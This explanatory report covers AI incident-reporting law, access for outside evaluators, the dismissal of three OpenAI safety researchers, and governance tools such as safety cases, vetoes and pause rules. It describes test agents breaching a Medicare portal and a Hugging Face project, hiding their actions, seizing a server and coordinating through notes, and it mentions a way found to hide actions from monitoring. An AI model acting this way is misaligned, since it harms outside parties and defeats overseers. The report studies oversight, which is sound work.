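American and European laws on advanced AI include requirements to report incidents, but lawmakers wrote them mainly with disasters and released models in mind.

| Rule | Deadline | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Can be covered, but the harm or danger must be very serious |
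| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | Probably much as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Probably not, if the model has never been on the market |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for the most severe incidents, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Probably the same limit, since the code spells out duties under the Act |

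Under California law, critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures somebody, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at the Medicare portal hurt nobody physically, so it would probably not qualify. A lawyer could more easily argue that the Hugging Face incident qualifies, because agents tried to hide what they were doing, but the company could reply that the danger fell far short of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like the one involving the wiki.

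The European rules set lower thresholds for harm, but Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. The Next Web points out that the internal prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. It is unclear whether the article would cover the unreleased model that entered the Medicare portal either. If the code's five-day limit had applied, the five days would have begun by August 12, and a report would have been due by August 17. That report would have gone to European authorities, not to Australia.

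The wiki doesn't clearly fit any of the code's categories, because it involved neither an obvious security breach nor serious harm. OpenAI reported it to the European Commission anyway. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report but would not say when. Nolan also says American politicians complained that OpenAI had refused to tell Congress about similar cases. OpenAI's lawyers may have taken a possible legal duty in Europe more seriously than a congressman's letter, but the company may have had other reasons for treating the two differently.

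A clear reporting deadline can settle an argument inside a company, because the person who wants to report no longer has to prove that doing so is wise. But someone still has to decide whether an incident is reportable. OpenAI's governance framework describes triaging and investigating a potential safety incident, then analysing whether it meets the legal criteria. New York's 72-hour deadline starts running only when the developer has made its own determination. A team that regards an incident as a research question may never send it to the lawyers who would recognise a legal duty to report it.

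Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company is also reviewing its agents' tests since November 2025 for other breaches. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its searches and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

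Those searches show a problem with any law whose reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI learned about the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. A new law could remove the advantage of not searching by requiring developers to search their records and report what they find.

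## What happens when safety and security staff disagree about outside reviewers?

Outside reviewers can check what an AI developer says about its own incidents only if the developer gives them access. In summer 2026, OpenAI let a few reviewers examine the Hugging Face breach and, separately, its monitoring system. Staff disagreed about how much these reviewers should see. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had pressed for more outside review. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers say this was a pretext.

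### Two duties over the same information

Safety researchers want outsiders to check their findings because they may have missed something and because the public has little reason to trust their employer's claims. Security officers worry that anyone who learns a design could leak it.

Safety and security staff are often arguing over the same facts. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, a person familiar with past reviews said that information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. One example is a model's architecture, the design that determines how it processes information. Reasoning models work through problems in writing before they answer, and people can read that writing for signs of misbehaviour. A different architecture might do more of the thinking internally,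 so the writing would reveal less. A reviewer who wanted to know how much of the thinking was internal would ask about the architecture, which is one of the company's most valuable secrets.

Security staff have reasons beyond commercial ones to refuse. Someone can reveal a design idea in one conversation, so the company can't protect it just by watching for large file transfers. Attackers can also target reviewers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and had later probed its public-facing systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions that include monitoring its logs for compromised accounts and testing its security at least once a year.

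A leaked design could also make AI more dangerous. After the press reported on Astra's design in September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said publicly that he worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If rivals copied such a design, secrecy would have been the safer policy. But companies can't agree to avoid a design unless their staff can discuss it, at least in general terms.

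### The argument over METR's access

The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had worked on this problem before they joined OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-written with Wang and others, that argued for preserving monitorability, which is people's ability to see from a model's written reasoning what it is about to do.

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. According to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorised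 him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the breach. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that outside groups couldn't see OpenAI's intellectual property, which comes from the research she oversees. Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. In the published account, the executive responsible for safety was therefore defending secrecy against a safety researcher, and no security officer appears in the argument.

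OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry, with Korbak as its main technical contact. It first allowed the outside team two days on site, then invited them back twice. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* pointed out that the team could answer only seven agreed questions and could not run the prototype mainly responsible for the breach. OpenAI said it had closed the prototype to its own researchers too.

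Because they had so little time, the investigators used OpenAI's models for much of the reading, and OpenAI paid for about $400,000 worth of computing. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the breach. In one case, the AI analysis did not make clear that an agent's disguised change to a private Hugging Face project was malicious. Greenblatt, who worked on the inquiry, later wrote that the AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

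Korbak seems to have been right that the original terms were too tight, since OpenAI later extended them. But a limited inquiry still produced a very unflattering report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the report's opening, which includes an assurance that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

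### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak, and its investigators questioned the three researchers and other employees. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see his messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

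About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings. The three researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies on October 8, and OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The table compares their explanations. OpenAI's side includes a statement it gave NPR for KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers' side comes from their posts on X, their comments to the Journal, and the letter as described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

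| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | They broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and dissent played no part | OpenAI punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outsiders |
| Contact with outside researchers | The mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group | Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
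| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | She had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |
| Explanation at the time | OpenAI keeps individual employment matters private | None of the three received a written explanation of what they had mishandled |

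OpenAI's position on Wang is hard to follow. In its first statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI accused the three researchers of breaking policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. If Wang's access was not a problem, OpenAI presumably objects to what she did with the information or to something else. She says she never shared the email's contents.

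Balesni's case may depend on what OpenAI authorised. A manager who allowed him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal might not have meant to let him send the document, or use Signal to do it. No public record shows the wording. It is also unclear what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who decided to dismiss them, and whether the company found the source of the leak.

Even clear proof that they broke a rule would not settle OpenAI's motive, because OpenAI could have warned them instead. The best evidence would be how it treated others who did the same thing. The inquiry covered other employees, but nobody has reported whether any of them had used Signal for work and kept their jobs.

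It looks suspicious that all three were outspoken, but a fair leak inquiry could also have led to them. Wang estimated that signers of the summer's petition to slow AI development made up about 8% to 10% of employees at the leading labs. If one employee in ten is outspoken, the chance that three picked at random would all be outspoken is 1 in 1,000. Leak inquiries don't pick people at random, though. Outspoken safety researchers probably talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do, so a fair search for someone who had leaked to Greenblatt would have started with them.

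OpenAI had dismissed people after a leak inquiry before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He says the company told him that it fired him rather than warning him because of his security memo to the board, though OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure. The researchers dismissed in 2026 faced similar accusations, although they wanted the company to show outsiders more and Aschenbrenner thought it guarded its secrets too loosely.

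### What a dismissal does to the next warning

Even if the dismissals were justified, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can only guess how risky it is to talk to a reviewer.

An employee might pass on a warning only if the chance that it is correct is more than ten times her chance of losing her job over it. If she puts the risk of dismissal at 0.5%, she will report anything that is more than 5% likely to be true. If the October dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, she will stay silent unless she is more than 50% sure, so she won't tell the reviewer about a danger that has a 30% chance of being real. If OpenAI had published the rule that the three broke, and she knew she wasn't breaking it, her estimate might have stayed at 0.5%.

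The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, but the public note of October 9 contains no such statement.

There is some evidence that staff are afraid, but it is thin. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute and didn't name them, though people who were afraid would be unlikely to want to be named. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, warned staff at AI labs that they could be fired at any moment, but she had already left, so her warning isn't firsthand evidence of how current staff feel. Mowshowitz observed that current employees had not commented. Fear could explain this, but so could an ordinary reluctance to discuss a colleague's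 dismissal in public.

The NPR, Associated Press and Journal accounts mention no staff survey and no reply from the board. The number of safety concerns staff raised before and after October would be a better measure, but it would need careful interpretation because employees had more to report after a summer of incidents.

The former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar complaint earlier, describing in Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AI as capable as people. He also said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what staff could publish. If some employees were already holding back in 2024, the dismissals can't fully explain any silence now.

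Two resignations in 2026 are weak evidence about fear. David Robinson's published complaint about OpenAI was mainly about rushed launches. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, before the dismissals, so they can't have influenced him. His case is better evidence of the effects outside review can have. He told the Journal that METR's report on the breach had shocked him, and days later he resigned with a public warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. After that, a safety researcher might want to invite more reviewers, while a communications director might want fewer.

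### What reviewers may see at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the two companies' terms turned out to be quite different.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. It compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A week later, METR and Redwood Research described their summer pilot at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the pilot's terms. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The table includes Apollo because more is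 public about its terms.

| Terms | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood, July to August | OpenAI and Apollo, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six | Two, accompanied on site, for three weeks | Six, for four months |
| May see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Internal code and documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
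| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | No list known | Internal chat, and whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| May talk to | Employees, much as a colleague would | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others on request |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories set in advance, with no veto | OpenAI | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
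| May discuss redactions publicly | Yes, without revealing the content | No | Yes, to explain how they affect the conclusions |

The pilot was useful to OpenAI despite its tight terms. In three weeks, the two reviewers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system, and a possible way for agents in the coding tool Codex to get around their security limits. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary and couldn't tell how much OpenAI had removed.

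Anthropic's terms are much more generous, but only METR has them. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, has a narrower task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open as they went on.

The agreement also leaves out model architecture, the main subject of the monitorability dispute. METR can read a Claude model's reasoning and may notice it becoming harder to follow, but it can't examine the design to find out why, or whether the next model will be worse. The conflict between review and secrecy therefore remains, but Anthropic has put the boundary in writing, so its employees can know which subjects to avoid before they speak to METR.

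If someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its reviewers, the reviewers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So before an OpenAI employee has explained her concern, the company could learn that she contacted a reviewer. METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff.

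Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement is sensible because one employee may be misinformed and a published error would be hard to correct, but it also gives OpenAI some control over findings that nobody wrote down. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

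The other November agreements are narrow too. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI employees use. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Korbak described Altman's promise as an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

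Some of OpenAI's terms directly address the security staff's fears. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure site, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods are presumably meant to stop a reviewer from going straight to a rival.

### Does the law protect someone who talks to a reviewer?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers from retaliation for reporting risks if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An alignment researcher would probably qualify, but a product engineer who came across the same problem might not. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

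The law also limits whom she can tell. She can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Private reviewers are not on the list, even if the company invited them in. METR's staff at Anthropic have company computers and office space, but they don't work for Anthropic.

SB 53 would therefore not protect Balesni's exchange with Greenblatt or Korbak's messages to METR. It also wouldn't protect Wang's opening of an email, because that wasn't a report to anyone. Balesni's conversations with a senior executive and a board member would have a better chance of protection if he could show that less readable models posed a specific and substantial danger. That would be hard to show because the design might never be built.

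Internal warnings could still matter a great deal in court. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Such a case would test the company's motive, which the public statements leave open. No such claim appears in the published accounts of the dismissals.

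Federal law gives employees who disclose trade secrets one narrow protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets them reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Building an AI model that is hard to monitor isn't generally illegal, so this may not help a safety researcher much. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would also protect reports about dangers that break no law. It does not appear to have been enacted by late 2026, and it too covers reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company rather than outside reviewers.

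An employee who wants legal protection for reporting a concern outside her company therefore has to take a confusing training log to a government office that may have no one who can interpret it. METR's staff could interpret it, but she would be relying on her employer's permission to show it to them.

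## Which arrangements help a company handle a split well?

A company can't stop its safety staff, lawyers and product managers from disagreeing, but it can decide beforehand who has to prove what, who may stop a test and what goes on record. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, often adopting them after a fatal accident. Most of the arrangements at AI developers are new or only planned, so much of the evidence comes from spaceflight, aviation and banking.

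### Who has to prove what?

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from leaking out of the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, because the shuttle had never flown with colder ones. NASA's managers challenged their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled the engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

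The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed the advice at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the engineers' objections. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that people in such meetings normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that this time the engineers had to prove it was not. They couldn't, because their charts showed seal damage on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one, which made the link with temperature look weak.

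The records contained stronger evidence than anyone noticed that night. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley added the flights without seal damage, which the engineers had left out of their comparison. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic seal failure at 31°F, roughly the temperature at launch, and about a 2% chance at 60°F. Nobody in the meeting had these figures, and when neither side can prove much, the side with the burden of proof loses.

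In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed their own rules on the evening before the launch, contrary to the usual picture of them as reckless. Over several years, the agency had held formal reviews after flights with damaged seals, and each time engineers, including Thiokol's, had explained why the damage was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The managers also routinely questioned every engineering claim hard, and the recommendation against launching did not meet their usual standards because it was based on a weak correlation.

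These accounts suggest different remedies. If the managers gave in to a customer, NASA needed to put the burden of proof back on the people who wanted to fly. If Vaughan is right, NASA already had a rule like that, and years of paperwork had satisfied it. Demanding proof doesn't help much when the people who provide it have also come to accept the problem.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases would put the burden of proof on the people who want to train a model. Safety-critical industries have long used these structured arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as release. A developer might argue that its model can't do something dangerous, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely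 to try.

After a training team at OpenAI writes its case for a run, someone else writes a dissent report, according to Bu in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The dissenter looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Bu doesn't make clear whether the dissenter comes from another team. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff later discover something that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to start pausing all the affected runs.

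A safety case could have brought out what OpenAI's staff knew in May. Its author would probably have claimed that agents in the ExploitGym tests could not reach the internet from their sandbox, and the team that had seen agents online knew this was false. But the safety case would have revealed the error only if the author had asked that team or the dissenter had found it. The September guidelines would not strictly have applied to ExploitGym, which was a test, because they cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

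The vetoes address differing stakes because they let the most cautious reviewer decide. In an invented example, a company considers 100 runs, 10 of them unsafe. Each of three reviewers objects to 60% of the unsafe runs and 10% of the safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Unsafe runs stopped, out of 10 | Safe runs stopped, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 9.4 | 24.4 |
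| Two reviewers must object | 6.5 | 2.5 |

With vetoes, the company stops about 3 more unsafe runs and 22 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if an unsafe run does more than about eight times as much damage as stopping a safe one. In practice the rules' results would differ less, since reviewers who read the same document tend to miss the same things.

A veto can also be hard to use. OpenAI's safety department reports to the vice-president of research and safety, so a head of safety could have to block her own boss's project. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a measure that might help. The leaders responsible for a training run would answer in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident, which would give them a personal reason to care about safety as well as finishing the run.

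OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slow down releases. Slower releases hurt a company more if its rivals don't accept the same requirements. OpenAI therefore called for common standards in a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published around the end of November. Under these standards, every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards.

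Safety cases can also be written as a formality, without testing whether the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led a review for the British government, found in 2009 that the document was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service so long. Vaughan had found much the same assumption at NASA.

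OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, and calls them an "aspirational north star". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought they would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. David Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's safety reports, is more pessimistic about rules in general. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the culture of AI companies and wants them to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human errors.

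### An engineering authority without a schedule

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost another shuttle after managers turned down a request from engineers. About 82 seconds into Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers who studied the launch film wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three requests for pictures and eight missed opportunities to learn about the damage. Managers cancelled one request that had already reached the Defense Department. They wanted to know who had a mandatory need for the pictures, but the engineers couldn't show the damage was serious without seeing it. Columbia broke up during its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

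At that point, the engineers were asking NASA only for pictures, a much smaller step than changing the mission. In the threshold model, an action with very little downside should have a very low threshold, so a company can sensibly let one worried employee order an investigation even if halting a test takes more agreement. The pictures could have mattered, too, because the board thought a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had known about the damage early on.

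The board recommended an independent technical authority. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself whether a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

An AI developer could give a similar group control over a requirement such as having somebody monitor the model's reasoning during any test with safeguards switched off. Under that arrangement, a research leader who wanted to run ExploitGym without monitoring would have needed an exception from people who had no release date to meet. The group could also have ruled that agents leaving notes for one another was an anomaly, even if the test's owners disagreed.

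NASA had a dispute of this kind in June 2006. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, advised against the next launch of Discovery because foam might come off the fuel tank again. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July, though one safe flight doesn't prove Griffin was right. He did know their objections when he overruled them, unlike the officials who launched Challenger.

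A group that never has to deliver anything may say no too easily, because it loses nothing from a false alarm, and it may know less than the people doing the work. OpenAI has instead moved safety engineers closer to research, where they may come to share the researchers' reasons for wanting a run to succeed.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A shuttle launch was a single scheduled event that officials had to approve. AI developers run many tests and training jobs at once, and trouble can start weeks into one of them. The harm can also fall on outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, whereas astronauts had volunteered for a dangerous job.

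The engineers at Thiokol also had two dozen flights to learn from and a physical explanation for why cold was dangerous. AI developers have much less evidence to work with, because each new model may behave differently from the last. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries gradually learned from accidents how to be safe, while some harms from AI could be global or irreversible. They add that an advanced model might conceal what it can do. The Thiokol engineers didn't have this problem when testing O-rings.

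NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule, but no rival was about to launch a shuttle in its place. An AI company that pauses has to wonder whether its competitors are pausing too. This makes each delay more harmful to the company, though not to the public.

These differences make a single review before launch less useful for AI than it was for the shuttle. A developer also needs a way to stop ongoing work quickly on limited evidence.

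### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August requires a pause unless the paged teams can show that the alarm is false. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires the monitoring behind the rule during reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. It extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

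Toyota has long had a similar rule on its assembly lines. A worker who notices a fault can pull a cord without first persuading anyone that the fault justifies stopping the line. The line stops at a fixed point unless a team leader has dealt with the problem by then.

The 30-minute rule would probably not have applied on June 27, at least as OpenAI describes it. The rule covers the most serious alerts from the system that examines models' reasoning and actions, but that day's alert came from a network security tool that had detected a port sweep. OpenAI could extend the rule to network alerts, but staff would then need to know what counts as a false alarm. The June alert was accurate, because agents were scanning the network, but the hacking test offered an innocent explanation. Staff would have had to pause if an alarm is false only when the reported event didn't happen, but could have carried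 on if an innocent explanation also makes it false.

The new monitoring might have helped a day earlier, when agents took over the Artifactory server. OpenAI designed the system to detect unauthorised access, and a page about that takeover would probably have fallen under the rule. This is a guess, because OpenAI's published replay results concern July.

The number of needless pauses under the rule depends on how many false alarms staff can clear in half an hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's monitoring system sends 200 alerts in a year, of which 4 are real and 196 are false. Staff clear three quarters of the false ones in time and pause activities needlessly for the other 49. They also pause the 4 dangerous activities, so only 4 of the 53 pauses, or about 7.5%, are warranted.

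The product manager and the lawyer from the earlier example would disagree about this rule. If each pause costs $1 million, the year's pauses cost $53 million. She thinks an escape would cost $5 million, so preventing four would save $20 million. He thinks an escape would cost $20 million, so preventing four would save $80 million. A company that adopts the rule sides with him for the whole year, so the two no longer need to argue at every alarm.

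It could also persuade her by making pauses cheaper. At $300,000 each, 53 pauses would cost about $16 million, less than the $20 million she expects to save. Faster investigation would work too. If staff could clear 95% of the false pages in time, they would pause about 14 times a year, at a cost of $14 million.

The example assumes that staff never dismiss a real alarm. After dozens of needless pauses, they may start to call alarms false to keep work moving, and the researchers whose jobs they interrupt may encourage this. At Anthropic, reviewers wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments even without a 30-minute deadline. A company could check for this by having someone re-examine a sample of dismissed alarms. OpenAI has not published how many pages its system sends or how many lead to pauses, so outsiders can't tell whether its numbers are better or worse than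 the example's.

A pause rule also doesn't cover when to resume, so it would not have prevented the restart of July 7.

### Severity levels and named decision-makers

In May and June, OpenAI's staff had to judge for themselves whether agents leaving notes on a server was worth reporting to their superiors. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI announced a misalignment protocol that would leave less to their judgement by listing the behaviours they must escalate and the response to each level of severity. The examples so far are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing another company's security controls.

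The protocol will specify who may pause work and approve a restart, which teams must join a response, and who decides whether to isolate systems or notify affected parties.

The trigger "unauthorised coordination between agents" fits the Artifactory message board almost perfectly. Had it been in force, the team that saw the board in May and the responders who found it on June 27 would both have had to report it, even if they thought it harmless. The leaders who repaired the server in July might then have known about it. But OpenAI wrote the list of triggers after studying this incident, so the fit is weak evidence of how well the list would work in the next one.

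Clear levels could also make warnings more believable. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser can call any problem "severe", so the executive discounts the word. If a company defines its highest level as an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox that should have blocked it, colleagues can check the logs. The adviser then can't inflate the level, though they can still exaggerate what the event means.

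No list will include behaviour that nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies 0% for their commitments to look for unknown risks. A company could add a level for anything staff can't explain, but it would get many more reports, most of them false alarms. Aghion and Tirole's work suggests that executives who receive more reports than they can read will end up approving whatever their subordinates recommend.

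Most companies have planned more thoroughly for releases than for incidents. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to develop or deploy a model, but five scored 10% or less for their escalation procedures. Nvidia scored highest for escalation, with 75%, partly because it promises regular safety drills. A drill takes a few hours of staff time and can reveal, before a real incident, that two people both think they are in charge or that neither does.

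Naming a decision-maker ends a dispute quickly, but it means adopting that person's risk threshold. If the head of research approves restarts, tests will probably resume sooner than if the head of security does. The choice of decision-maker therefore deserves at least as much attention as the list of triggers. OpenAI does not appear to have published the finished protocol, so outsiders don't know whom it chose.

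### Putting dissent on the record

An executive who reads that "the safety team rates the risk as medium" can't tell whether the team was unanimous or voted five to three. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that would reveal the difference. Its 28 criteria cover how developers should report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. One requires developers to state whether or not there was notable disagreement over the results. For full marks, they must also summarise any disagreement and explain how they responded to it.

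McCaslin and colleagues include sample text about a fictional company, in which three of the eight core members of a safety team object to a "Medium Risk" rating. One finds some observations from a test more worrying than the scores and wants a higher rating. Another wants four to six more weeks of testing by people who try to misuse the model. The third expects the model to improve quickly after release and wants the company to plan for a higher risk within three months.

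In the story, three outside experts review the arguments for three days. They support the majority two to one but call the minority's concerns technically sound. The chief executive and the chief safety officer then hear both sides, keep the rating, and add closer monitoring and an earlier retest. The company also shares every position with the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

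This example is invented, and it conveniently involves a dispute that outside experts can help with. All three dissenters disagree with their colleagues about what the evidence means or how much of it they need, and nobody accuses anyone of caring too much about the launch date. If a product manager and a lawyer agreed on the probability of harm but not on how much risk to accept, a panel of biologists would have little to add.

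At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who objects to an official position can file a "differing professional opinion" for a panel to review, and can propose one of the panel's members. The employee then gets an answer from people who did not make the original decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no comparable process for a member who is outvoted.

A written objection also gives an executive more to lose, because if she overrules it and something goes wrong, she can't claim that nobody warned her. But lawyers may advise staff not to write objections down, because plaintiffs could use them in court to show that the company was warned. In a team of eight, a dissenter is easy to identify even if unnamed. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive details, which protects people but also makes it easier to reduce a serious dispute to a bland sentence.

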